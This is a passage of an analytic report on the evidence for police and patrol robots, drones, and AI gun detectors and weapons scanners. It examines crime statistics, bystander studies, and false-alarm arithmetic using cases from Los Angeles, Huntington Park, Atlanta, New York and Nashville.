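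The Los Angeles figures are consistent with this. Nine of the city's officers were injured in police shootings in 2023, according to NBC Los Angeles' *LAPD use of force, shootings increased in 2023*, while the review of SWAT covered ten years and included only three cases with injured officers. The robot dog was deployed three times in 2023.

SWAT attends only a small part of the city's dangerous police work. It normally deploys only when a suspect is thought to be armed, holds a position of advantage, refuses to surrender, and either is suspected of a crime or poses a threat. In 2024 it formally screened 320 incidents in which officers had asked for its help. It went to 124 and gave advice on the other 196. At that rate, the robot dog's four uses in 2024–25 would be about 3 percent of a year's deployments.

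The gap is even wider for search and arrest warrants. SWAT took part in 14 high-risk warrants in 2024 and gave advice on 1,475 others, so detectives or other units served nearly all of them without SWAT. Some of those must have involved an armed person behind the door. SWAT tries to take the most dangerous warrants itself, so the other 1,475 were presumably safer on average, but there were about a hundred times as many.

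When the department asked for the robot dog, it listed active shootings as one of the uses, but they are among the least suitable because every minute matters. According to the inspector general's review, police no longer expect SWAT to respond first because it takes too long to assemble. Patrol officers, who don't carry robot dogs in their cars, now train to go in themselves.

A robot dog may still be useful at the few incidents it attends, just as a ladder truck can be useful to a fire department that seldom needs it. But even a robot dog that made every SWAT standoff perfectly safe would barely change the number of officers hurt in a city each year, so a department-wide fall in injuries after a purchase would be weak evidence that the robot had made officers safer.

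### What the drone evidence adds

Police have much better data on flying drones than on robot dogs. Chula Vista's drones responded to more than 16,000 calls between the program's start in 2018 and 2023, according to Isaacs and colleagues. That is enough calls for meaningful figures on the city's average response times and the share of calls it closes without sending an officer. Los Angeles is catching up, with more than 3,500 police drone flights in 2025, according to KNX News' *LAPD drone use increases, with 3,500+ flights in 2025*.

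But the results aren't controlled comparisons either. Chula Vista's drone operators closed nearly a quarter of their calls without an officer. *LAPD on Track to Launch Drone as First Responder Program* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police could cancel ground units in roughly 10 percent of responses during a six-month pilot with about 3,000 flights. The gap could come from which calls each city chose, how willing its supervisors were to leave a caller without a visit, or how quickly officers got there. A department that sends drones to many minor complaints will close more calls without an officer than one that saves them for shootings.

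Very little of this applies to robot dogs. Most of a drone's advantage comes from arriving before officers, when it can still show that nobody needs to come. A robot dog arrives after them, and dozens of people may already be there by the time it leaves its truck. About 40 police personnel deployed to the standoffs that the Los Angeles inspector general's staff watched.

The benefit of seeing a scene before anyone approaches does carry over from drones to robots. In Chula Vista, a drone camera revealed that a supposed gun was a lighter, and a robot on the Hollywood bus could in principle have revealed that the gun there was a BB gun. For this to work, the image has to reach the person making the decisions. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General credited drones with helping supervisors and reducing the risk to officers, but its staff noted that the command posts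 they visited had no screen where the commander could watch live video. The same office's list of tools that help SWAT avoid force includes armored vehicles, chemical agents, aerial support and negotiators, but not the robot dog.

Drones can also do some of the same work as robot dogs inside buildings. In two of the four logged Los Angeles deployments, police wanted both machines or used both. On South Figueroa Street, a drone went in first and showed officers the cluttered floor. It could presumably see much of the rest of the apartment too, in which case the robot dog added only what the drone had missed.

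A robot dog's advantage over a drone could be substantial, because drones sometimes miss people. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (2025) publishes a log of its drone flights that includes the unsuccessful ones. On March 11, 2025, a drone sent to find an armed, barricaded suspect in Los Angeles didn't locate him, but a drone sent to another barricade succeeded. A robot dog can open a closed door and look under a bed, so it might well find people a small drone can't. Nobody has published a count of how often robot dogs do this.

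Drones also cost much less per use. Los Angeles plans to spend about $3.9 million on 24 drones, docking stations and a three-year contract. At the recent rate of flights, that is roughly $200 to $400 a flight, compared with about $13,900 for each use of the robot dog. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most drone flights are short trips to ordinary calls, while a robot dog may spend hours at a siege. A fairer test would send both machines into the same buildings, perhaps in training exercises with officers playing the suspects, and record which one finds the suspect first.

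## Robots on routine patrol: crime results and public reaction

Police send tactical robots to incidents where they already suspect someone or something. The Lubbock County Sheriff's Office in Texas, for example, sends robots to barricaded suspects and suspicious packages as often as several times a month, according to WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds*. Patrol robots cover the same garage or apartment complex night after night, and almost no one they pass is suspected of anything.

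Police buy tactical robots mainly to protect officers, while cities and landlords buy patrol robots to reduce crime, so the two should be judged by different results. The burden also shifts to passers-by, whom a patrol robot may film, question or order to leave. Patrols should be easier to evaluate than standoffs, because a robot that works every night at a fixed site produces months of data, and there are usually similar sites nearby without a robot for comparison.

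Most of the evidence concerns wheeled robots. Knightscope's K5, used in Dublin, Ohio, in Times Square and in Huntington Park, California, is a little over five feet tall, weighs some 400 pounds and rolls on two wheels, Landymore wrote in Futurism. The Daxbots that patrolled in Oregon and Arizona also have wheels. The legged patrol robots are the robot dogs at Atlanta apartment complexes, at some stadiums and in some Chinese cities. A robot dog can climb to an upstairs landing, which a K5 can't, so a canceled K5 contract isn't strong evidence against robot dogs. But both rely on the idea that a moving camera with a loudspeaker deters crime.

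### Thirteen of 21 programs ended

In a count published with 404 Media, the nonprofit outlet Proof News found at least 21 security robot deployments in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended (Iowa Public Radio, *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops*, 2026). Reporters searched news articles for deployments and asked the contract holders whether each was still running. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

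More of the programs may have ended, because some contract holders didn't reply. But a count that starts from news articles also misses programs that were never covered, and these may be the ones that last for years. In October 2026 one company, Undaunted, was providing 134 robots in apartment complexes across metro Atlanta, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). At two robots per complex, that would be 67 sites, more than three times the 21 programs Proof News found nationally. The "13 of 21" figure therefore describes publicized programs and shouldn't be read as a failure rate for the industry.

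A program can also end without having failed, since pilots have end dates. Salem, Oregon, used three Daxbots for three months to deter trespassing in a downtown parking garage. The robots recorded number plates and shared data with police. The pilot ended in April 2026, and the city said it had no more funding for robot security. Complaints about the garage have been "drastically down" since then, a police sergeant told Proof News, but he didn't know whether the cause was new traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the robots. If complaints had fallen during the pilot, people would probably have credited the robots.

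Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, declined to discuss the ended programs. The company has lost money since it was founded in 2013, and in 2026 it bought a firm that supplies human guards. Li now argues for combining robots with human guards.

### Dublin and Times Square

Dublin's robot, DubBot, began patrolling the Rock Cress Parking Garage on July 25, 2025, and the city ended the pilot on May 12, 2026. In that time DubBot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests, according to *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). A city spokeswoman said the technology "did not fully meet our operational needs." Dublin also paid for a second robot, meant for a park, but never deployed it.

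The two robots cost $128,080 for a year. The city expects $60,532 back, which leaves $67,548, or about $230 for each day that DubBot was on duty. That is a defensible price for a security presence. One guard covers roughly a quarter of the week, so guarding a garage around the clock would take at least four, at about $40,000 a year each. But a guard can also walk a frightened driver to her car or give first aid.

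Finding no crime is weak evidence for or against DubBot. The robot may have deterred criminals, it may have missed crimes, or the garage may have had hardly any crime to begin with. If the garage normally had two recorded crimes a year, there would be about a 20 percent chance of none in that period without a robot. The city's records from earlier years could help separate these explanations, and a comparison with another garage would help more.

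New York's K5 robot patrolled the Times Square subway station overnight, but by the end of the pilot it was reportedly sitting unused in an empty storefront. City leaders didn't answer when Proof News asked why they hadn't renewed the program, and the police didn't respond to WORLD. The public learned almost nothing about crime from the trial, even though it took place in one of the busiest stations in the country.

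### What the Huntington Park figures show

The best-known numbers in favor of patrol robots come from the 23-acre Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, where a K5 began patrolling in June 2019. Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) reproduces an analysis that the police department gave to the city council.

| Police activity in the park | June–December 2018, no robot | June–December 2019, with robot | Change |
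|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded entries | 277 | 249 | −10% |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |

The 27 percent rise in arrests amounts to three people. If the robot had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than two-thirds of the time. Even the police chief, Cosme Lozano, could credit the robot with few arrests, so the figure shouldn't be used to promote it.

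The fall in crime reports, from 48 to 26, is more impressive. If the incidents were independent, a gap that wide would arise by chance only 1 to 2 percent of the time. Something in the park probably changed, but it may not have been the robot. According to Knightscope, residents had raised concerns about safety in the park and the city was looking for a remedy. If 2018 was an unusually bad year, some improvement was likely even without the robot. The analysis has no comparison park and doesn't check whether crime moved to nearby streets.

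Citations fell from 120 to 38, which could mean that people behaved better or that officers, who decide when to write citations, spent less time in the park. Fewer officers would also file fewer incident reports. If no entry belongs to two categories, the number of entries that led to no report, arrest or citation rose from 98 to 171, which does not fit easily with the claim that the robot reduced the need for police.

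The police told the council that the robot had been "operating at full capacity" throughout these months. But a news report from October 2019, preserved in the AI Incident Database, describes a fight in the park that put a woman in the hospital with head trauma. A man nearby had to call 911 on his phone. Lozano explained that the robot's alert button, which was supposed to reach the police, wasn't yet connected to the department, and that they needed more time to get all the features working. The robot had been on patrol since June. The manufacturer had also credited the city for four days of downtime that month, according to invoices in MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new "RoboCop" stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*. (The same records describe face and plate scanning, which raises separate problems.)

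A robot that couldn't call for help might still deter people who didn't know that. This may be the most plausible version of the claim, but if it's true, a cheaper dummy or a well-placed sign could have some of the same effect. The city was paying $8,000 a month, so seven months cost $56,000, or about $2,500 for each crime report avoided if the robot caused the whole drop.

Lozano remained a supporter. He and the city manager told lawmakers that the robot was having "a positive impact on crime and nuisance activity," and the council voted five to none to renew the contract for two years, according to Rocking Robots, a trade site. In a 2024 press release from Knightscope, he praised the K5 for helping police monitor public spaces and improving "the perception of our community." These benefits may be real, but they are different from a 46 percent fall in crime. Knightscope still quoted the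 2019 figures in that release, although the robot was in its sixth year. Five more years of police records from the same park would be a much better test.

These figures also grow in the retelling. WORLD reported them as results for the whole city of Huntington Park.

A second reported success comes from a Las Vegas apartment complex that was once among the city's top ten complexes for 911 calls. Within months of installing a K5 in 2020, both its manager and the police noticed less crime, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The police account carries some weight because they weren't selling the robot. But 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, which changed daily life at apartment complexes and could also explain the drop.

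### Robot dogs at Atlanta apartments

Undaunted, an Atlanta company, supplies robot dogs to landlords. One of the first began patrolling the 445 Cleveland apartments in late 2024, where residents call it Beth. It has a siren and 360-degree cameras. Beth's operator worked from Bogotá, Colombia, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex*.

Each patrol begins with fixed cameras, and 445 Cleveland has more than 30. At another complex, GE Lofts, software flags something on a camera and a remote team checks the alert, a resident explained in FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments*. If the team finds it suspicious, an operator releases the robot from its charging dock, steers it to the spot and talks to whoever is there. The robots are therefore mostly remote-controlled, though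 headlines often call them AI dogs.

The operator can then call the police. In DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, an alert appears on the map at the police department's Real Time Crime Center, and staff there can see, hear and speak through the robot, according to Bryan Dinner, founder of the company that makes it, in 95.5 WSB's *Robots join DeKalb County police in crime-fighting efforts* (2026). The apartment communities own the robots. The department says it doesn't monitor them continuously, and that authorized staff can open the feeds only during qualifying incidents, under a policy that includes audits, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026). Outsiders would need to see those audits to know whether the limits work.

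The strongest results that don't come from the seller are individual cases. DeKalb police used video from the robotic system to identify and arrest a murder suspect. This is a serious success, but the video helped solve a crime that had already happened, and one of the fixed cameras might have worked as well. WSB-TV reported that, according to Atlanta police, officers also stopped a car break-in on Drew Drive at about 3:40 a.m. on May 22 with help from Undaunted's robots.

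There is much less evidence about crime rates. In a March report by WSB-TV (2026), a property manager said that people used to sell drugs and break into cars in the parking lot, and that the complex was now 99.5 percent full. A tenant said she felt safer and no longer heard gunshots. Her experience matters, since feeling safe at home is part of what tenants pay for. However, occupancy is a poor measure of crime because it also depends on the rent and on what else is available nearby.

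Crime was also falling in parts of Atlanta for other reasons. Police data reported by WSB-TV show car break-ins down 41 percent and car thefts down 38 percent in one southwestern police zone, while the police force was expanding and youth crime was dropping across the city. At that rate, an apartment complex in the zone with 20 car break-ins one year might have about 12 the next without a robot dog. If the landlord had installed one in between, the robot would appear to have prevented eight break-ins.

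Undaunted now hopes to expand to Chicago. CBS News' *Undaunted Robotic Security looking to bring crimefighting robot dogs to Chicago* presents the plan as following success in Atlanta. The expansion would be a good opportunity to properly test whether the robots reduce crime. If 40 Chicago complexes signed up, the company could draw lots to decide which 20 get robots first, and a university could compare police-recorded crime in the two groups for six months. This would cost little, since a company can rarely install everything at once anyway.

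### Stadiums and Chinese cities

Stadiums have also used robot dogs for patrol. Boston Dynamics' robots worked at two stadiums during the 2026 World Cup, according to 404 Media, and a robot dog called Benzie has patrolled Atlanta's Mercedes-Benz Stadium at night with a human driver. Neither deployment seems to have produced any crime results. An effect on crime would be hard to measure at a tournament, because the robots are a small part of a huge security operation and there is no similar match without them for comparison.

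The evidence for the Chinese cases comes from state media. Xinhua showed a robot patrolling with a live police dog among ordinary people in a public place in Pu'er, a use closer to Atlanta's patrols than to Los Angeles's standoffs. Xinhua's pictures are good evidence that the patrol took place, but they don't show whether crime fell, how often the robot stopped anyone, or what people who disliked it could do about it.

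### How bystanders respond

In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot dog's manner affects how safe people feel around it. They programmed a Spot with an arm to be either "dominant," trotting on extended legs with the arm raised, or "submissive," crawling on bent legs with the arm tucked in. Its top speed was half a meter per second in both modes.

The 21 volunteers were recruited through a mailing list at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Each walked past the robot 32 times, half the time head-on in a corridor 1.2 meters wide and half the time at a crossing, with the two modes in random order. Motion trackers recorded the positions of the person and the robot. Afterwards the volunteers rated on a five-point scale how safe they had felt.

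The 21 volunteers rated the submissive robot 3.5 on average and the dominant one 3.2. The gap is small but consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Eleven volunteers described the dominant robot more negatively, using words such as "intimidating" and "scary". One felt the opposite, because the submissive robot's crouch resembled an animal stalking its prey.

The volunteers' movements didn't differ between the modes. They kept about the same distance from both robots and took about as long to get past. This could mean that mild unease doesn't change what people do, but the narrow corridor also gave them little choice of distance. In the head-on walks, mostly the people stepped around the robot, which hardly left its line. Residents who meet a patrol robot in a hallway may likewise have to give way.

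In the Delft study, people who had met Spot in person rated it slightly less safe than those who had only seen it in photos or videos (3.3 against 3.5), contrary to the researchers' expectations. Some said its stumbles and sudden changes of posture had unsettled them. Danny Garcia, whose company supplies Knightscope robots in San Diego, told WORLD that people's concerns fade once they see the robots' value. The Delft result is a small reason to doubt that familiarity is enough to ease concerns, although it compares only 11 people with 10.

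These findings are difficult to apply to policing. The volunteers were young, mostly male and highly educated, most of them already liked Spot, and they knew they were in a laboratory. None of them had reason to fear the police. The dominant posture may still be relevant, because a police operator who raises the arm to look through the gripper's camera puts the robot in a similar pose.

Several other experiments point to details that police could control. In one, reviewed by Hashimoto and colleagues, Hauser and others found that people who came across a robot dog had a better experience when a person held it on a leash. In another, Xu and others found that people kept farther away from a robot that stood still, because they couldn't tell what it would do next. Both findings favor making the person in charge visible, but people near a robot can't see an operator in Bogotá.

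People often react in a friendlier way when the robot is small and playful. For *Non-verbal Interaction and Interface with a Quadruped Robot* (2024), Shin, Evetts and colleagues took a Unitree Go1, which is less than 60 centimeters long, onto a university campus in Seoul, where a hidden researcher steered it and made it dance. Most passers-by were friendly, and many took photos or tried to pet its head. Some seemed scared and walked away, but the researchers didn't report how many. The study provides little evidence of how people would react to a robot that orders them to leave.

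People may stop obeying even a robot that gives orders. At a development in Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot told Adam Pioth to leave the premises, and he outwitted it in a video that aired on *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Pioth visited the robots often and later wrote them an affectionate farewell on Instagram. If burglars learn as quickly as he did that nothing happens after the warning, any deterrent effect may wear off within months, which a short pilot would miss.

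Public opinion is harder to measure than behavior in a corridor. According to the review by Hashimoto and colleagues, Moses and Ford found that sentiment in Twitter posts about robot dogs swung between excitement and fear with companies' videos and other media portrayals. Survey results could therefore depend on whether people had recently seen an advertisement with dancing robots or a film about killer robots. Twitter users also aren't a representative sample. There appear to be no representative surveys of people who live with police or patrol robots. The most useful survey would ask tenants and their visitors, including anyone a robot has told to leave, and would repeat the questions after a year.

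### New York's withdrawal and return

In 2021, New York City's police ended their lease on the robot dog Spot and returned it to Boston Dynamics after a public outcry. Critics objected to the cost and feared that police would use it to abuse force. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called such robots "surveillance ground drones" and said that police were testing them on "low-income communities of color," according to 404 Media. Her objection was partly about who was subjected to the testing, and it applied whether or not the robot had hurt anyone.

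The robot returned in April 2023 under a new mayor, the former police officer Eric Adams, who announced that "Digidog is out of the pound" (Matthews, 2023, *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog called 'creepy'*). The five uses counted by May 2024 do not resemble the roaming surveillance that critics had feared. The wheeled K5 robot, which the police tried out in the subway during the same period, came closer to it.

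New York's decisions to drop the robot and later bring it back are best understood as political judgments about what residents would accept. A city can legitimately make such judgments, but residents need to know what they are being asked to accept, and the city's inspector general later found gaps in what the police had disclosed. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told WORLD that authorities should ask communities whether they want these tools before spending money on them.

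### Does distance calm an encounter?

Supporters argue that a robot makes encounters calmer because nobody present can be hurt. Dinner told WSB-TV that his operators can de-escalate while "nobody's in harm's way." An operator thousands of miles away has no reason to panic and can't shoot someone who reaches into a pocket. This could greatly benefit people whom police would otherwise have confronted at gunpoint.

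Critics say that robots make policing less human. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a security firm near Columbus, Ohio, told Proof News that calming a tense situation takes a human touch that a robot can't provide. Her objection only partly applies in Atlanta, where a person speaks through the robot. But the resident still can't see a face and may not know whom to complain to. The operator may also miss things that a guard on the spot would notice, such as that the supposed intruder is a neighbor's son who has lost his keys.

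Video from one of Atlanta's robots shows two teenagers looking into parked cars. They ran when the robot approached and announced, "This area is restricted. Move away! Get back!" Nobody was hurt, and the robot may well have prevented a theft, but it scared the teenagers away, which is hard to call de-escalation. The same words shouted at someone who is confused, deaf or visiting a friend could start a confrontation.

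The case for the robot depends largely on what would have happened without it. Dinner says that operators ask people to follow the property's rules "so we don't have to send an officer." The case is strong when an officer would otherwise have come, because the robot replaces an armed encounter with an unarmed one. But the robot can also add an encounter where nobody would have come. Both must happen, and the balance probably differs between a complex with frequent break-ins and one where the cameras mostly catch teenagers sitting on a wall.

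Undaunted and its customers could measure this balance by recording, for each release of a robot, why the operator sent it, whether the person turned out to be a resident or guest, and whether police came. Comparing the number of police visits before and after installation would show whether the robots save trips, and the share of releases involving residents or guests would show how often the robots bother people who are allowed to be there.

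## How a detector produces an alert, and why most alerts can be wrong

At Atlanta apartment complexes, a robot dog usually leaves its charging dock because software has flagged something on a fixed camera. If the software was wrong, the robot may order a tenant away from his own car. Gun detectors are a good example of how such mistakes arise, because the target is specific and staff can usually find out afterwards whether there was a gun.

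### From camera frame to alert

The Virginia company Omnilert sells a visual gun detector that runs on a school's existing security cameras. The company says more than 600 schools have used it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The software searches video frames for people and the objects around them, The Baltimore Banner reported. When something resembles a gun, the software draws a box around it and attaches a score, which NewsChannel 5's *No metal detectors were in place during the shooting* described as the probability that the object is a weapon.

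Researchers have tried several ways to make the score more reliable. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) proposes two models. The first classifies whether a clip contains a gun, and the second locates the gun only in clips the first has labeled "Gun". Rastogi (2025), in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, also uses the person's posture, since someone aiming a pistol usually stands differently from someone holding a phone.

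All of this software learns from example images, and realistic ones are scarce. Rastogi's sources included a database of guns in films, web images with security-camera backgrounds and pictures made with generative AI. Films tend to show guns large and well lit, while a corridor camera may record one that is small, dark and half covered by a hand.

The software passes on only the objects whose score reaches a set threshold. Omnilert's staff look at these first and forward the worrying ones to the school, where officials decide whether to call the police. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the state's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software had flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. So out of every 10,000 flagged objects,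 about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required a call to the police. Matthews points out that the others weren't all mistakes, because some were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Detectors examine so many images that some false alarms are almost inevitable. Baltimore County's system covers 9,500 cameras. If the software examined only one frame a second from each, it would process about 820 million frames a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one frame in a million would produce about 820 false flags a day, although several might come from the same object. A laboratory score such as "99 percent of images classified correctly" therefore gives little idea of how often a detector will raise a false alarm in a real school.

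### Working out how many alerts are right

Three numbers determine precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be right. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real targets that the tool flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless people or objects that it flags. The base rate, *p*, is how common the target is among everything the tool examines. Then

precision = *s*·*p* / (*s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)).

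The top of the fraction is the share of all people scanned who are armed and flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share who are unarmed but flagged.

Suppose a detector scans a million people, 10 of whom are armed. It flags 90 percent of the armed people and only 0.1 percent of the others. That gives 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the alerts are right, even though the detector classified 99.9 percent of the people correctly.

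Better sensitivity would barely improve precision. Even if the detector caught all ten armed people, just under 1 percent of its alerts would be correct, because the thousand false alarms would remain. The base rate matters far more. If one person in 100 were armed instead of one in 100,000, about 90 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

Lowering the threshold catches more guns but also causes more false alarms. The invented figures below show how this trade-off might look for one detector scanning the same million people.

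| Threshold | Armed people flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 6 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Very high | 3 | 10 | 23% |

Most alerts are wrong in every row, and the detector whose alerts are most often right misses seven out of ten armed people. A school might sensibly choose the low or medium setting, since a missed gun can kill and a false alarm may take only a few seconds of attention. Low precision therefore does not prove that a detector is bad, but it becomes dangerous when people treat each alert as probably true.

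A second check can help a great deal. If human reviewers removed 96 percent of the false alarms in the medium row, as Omnilert's did with flagged objects in Baltimore County, about 40 would be left. If they also kept all nine real guns, the share of forwarded alerts that were right would rise to 18 percent, so most would still be false.

A detector's score can be accurate for the images used to tune it and far too high in a school. The lawsuit over a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Maryland, where police handcuffed a student who had been eating chips, alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. Suppose a developer tuned a detector on a set in which half the images contained guns, and its scores were accurate for that set. An image from the set that scored 90 percent would be nine times as likely to contain a gun as not. In a place where one object in 100,000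 is a gun, the same evidence would raise the chance of a real gun only to about one in 11,000.

### Turning up a scanner's sensitivity

Walk-through scanners look for weapons under clothes and in bags, where a camera can't find them. The best known is Express, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to measure the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). Staff watch an image on a tablet, and a box appears over the spot where the scanner has found something suspicious, Louisville Public Media (2023) reported.

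Evolv marketed Express as a way to find weapons without stopping people over their keys and laptops. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, sued the company over these claims in November 2024. In its complaint, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, the FTC argued that Express detects only metal objects and that some of those that aren't weapons can set it off. Harmless items such as laptops, binders and water bottles triggered alarms.

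In October 2022 a scanner at a New York school missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student, the FTC alleged. School officials raised the sensitivity setting, which lowered the threshold for an alert, and the false-alarm rate doubled to 50 percent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. If that is the share of harmless people who set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. Staff would then probably either let people through unchecked or search everyone, which they could do with a cheap metal detector.

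Evolv later offered schools a setting meant to find more knives. It warned that the scanners would still miss some, false alarms would increase and schools might need more staff. It also suggested using conveyor belts to carry harmless items around the scanner, which removes much of the advantage the company had advertised.

Express also detects some weapons better than others. In a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security that the BBC reported on in 2022, it missed large knives 42 percent of the time and detected certain pistols 92 percent of the time, according to the consumer group Truth in Advertising. Evolv had promoted the center as a "fully independent third party", but according to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report. If so, the results probably don't understate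 how well the scanner detects weapons.

Evolv settled, so no trial tested these allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from misrepresenting its detection, its false alarms or its test results, and certain schools got the right to cancel their contracts. Evolv can still publish accurate figures. The most useful ones for a buyer would be sensitivity and false-alarm rates measured at the same setting, because a company can make either look good by letting the other get worse.

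### New York's subway and a Bronx hospital

New York tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams had predicted that "every turnstile" would eventually be able to tell whether someone was carrying a gun, CBS News reported. Two months after the trial, and after repeated requests from City & State (2024), the police issued a brief statement that reported 2,749 scans, 12 knives found and 118 false alarms, and did not mention any guns.

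The police put the false-alarm rate at 4.29 percent, the share of scans that produced a false alarm. A commentary from Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, instead gave a "false positive rate" of 90 percent, because about nine out of ten alarms were false. Both calculations are right. The police's figure is useful to a rider who wants to know how likely the scanner is to stop her for nothing, but an officer who has just heard an alarm should go by the 90 percent figure.

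The police declined to say whether the knives the scanners found were illegal blades or tools such as pocket knives that riders are allowed to carry, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. If some were legal, fewer than one alarm in ten pointed to a real offense.

The trial was also too small to show whether the scanners can find guns. ArcaMax calculated that it averaged about 91 scans a day across the whole subway system. Finding no guns in so few scans is compatible with as many as one rider in about 900 carrying one. Some armed riders may also have avoided the scanners. Stars and Stripes (2024) noted that the police hadn't said how many people refused the searches, how long each screening took or how many officers it needed, which makes the burden on riders and police hard to judge. At a false-alarm rate of 4.29 percent, scanning a million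 riders would wrongly stop about 43,000 of them.

The much larger numbers from a Bronx hospital are more informative. The city installed Evolv scanners there in 2022, and the news site Hell Gate obtained the records, which TechYes summarized. Over seven months, 194,000 scans set off 50,000 alarms, and 85 percent of the alarms were false. Police officers triggered most of the real ones. Only 295 alarms, about one in 170, involved civilians with knives, guns or other weapons.

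That is less than 1 percent, much as in the worked example, but for different reasons. Armed civilians were far more common at the hospital than one in 100,000, and the scanner's false alarm rate was far higher than 0.1 percent. The 295 finds, about ten a week, still matter because some of those weapons might otherwise have reached an emergency room. Whether they justify roughly 42,500 false alarms depends on how quickly and politely staff resolved each one, and on whether a metal detector would have found the same weapons.

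### Finding weapons in schools

*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) also reports that one school district's AI detection system identified six real firearms. Keeping six guns away from students would be a serious benefit, and a count of false alarms alone would not show it. But judging the system's accuracy also requires the total number of alerts. Six guns in ten alerts would be a remarkable result, while six in 10,000 would mean that staff had spent a great deal of time on harmless objects, perhaps for good reason.

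The scanners in Rockford, Illinois, found five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops and other harmless devices, according to district data that NBC Chicago obtained. The district spent more than $2.5 million to install them at five high schools, or at least $500,000 per knife. That figure probably understates their value, because scanners may also persuade students to leave weapons at home. A Utah district told KSL that it had seen a "strong correlation" between installing Evolv scanners and a drop in weapons on campus.

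It is plausible that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, but this would be hard to confirm from the scanners' own counts. Finds could fall because fewer students brought weapons, because students brought them through another door, or because the scanners were set to be less sensitive. Evolv claims to have "detected and stopped" more than 355,000 weapons since 2022, but that count also doesn't show how many of those weapons anyone meant to use, how many belonged to people who could legally carry them, or how many more got through.

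### The gun that the cameras missed at Antioch

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded at least one other student and then killed himself. The school district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert's software, which sent no alert about his pistol before the shooting.

The next day, a district spokesman, Sean Braisted, said the gunman had been too far from the camera, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Distance matters because a detector works only from pixels, and a distant gun covers few of them. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026), for example, shrinks every image to 640 by 640 pixels before the software examines it. With a 90-degree lens, a 20-centimeter pistol held side-on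 five meters away would be about 13 pixels long in such an image. At 15 meters it would be about four pixels long and hard to tell from a phone or a shadow.

Omnilert gave a different explanation in a statement that WPLN News published. The company said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it was pointing at another part of the room. The same camera later flagged guns that police officers had drawn. This is decent evidence that the software was running, although guns held in plain view by officers may be easier to detect than a student's pistol across a crowded room.

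In one account, the pistol was in the picture but too small for the software to recognize. In the other, it was never in the picture because of the choice of cameras, so a better detector wouldn't have helped. The recording from that one camera could probably show which is right. In May 2026, a wounded student, Antonyous Henin, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system, arguing that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose the limits that distance, lighting and camera placement impose.

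A laboratory sensitivity figure usually measures the share of guns visible in an image that the software flags, while parents care about the share of guns in the building that it flags in time. The second share is smaller because the gun must come into view before the first shot, in front of a camera with the software, and the software must then flag it. If half of all guns came into view in time, a quarter of the cameras had the software, and the software flagged 90 percent of visible guns, the chance of a useful alert would be 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9, or about 11 percent.

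The first condition may be the hardest to meet. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union says that attackers often hide a weapon until shortly before they use it. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, says the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and in most cases starts an emergency response within 20 seconds. Even if that is accurate, 20 seconds is too long when a student draws a pistol and fires at once.

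Some attackers carry a rifle openly from the parking lot or through the halls, and a warning half a minute before the first shot could give teachers time to lock their doors. Marlow's conclusion that the technology has "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting therefore goes too far. Braisted believes Omnilert would have sent an alert in the 2023 shooting at Nashville's Covenant School, where the attacker came from outside. Nobody can test that now, but the argument is reasonable and suggests installing the software first on cameras that cover entrances and parking lots.

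The district has since added Omnilert to more cameras and installed Evolv scanners in all its middle and high schools. The scanners can find a concealed pistol, which the cameras can't, but they also stop far more students who have no weapon.

### A Wi-Fi sensor in Pennsylvania

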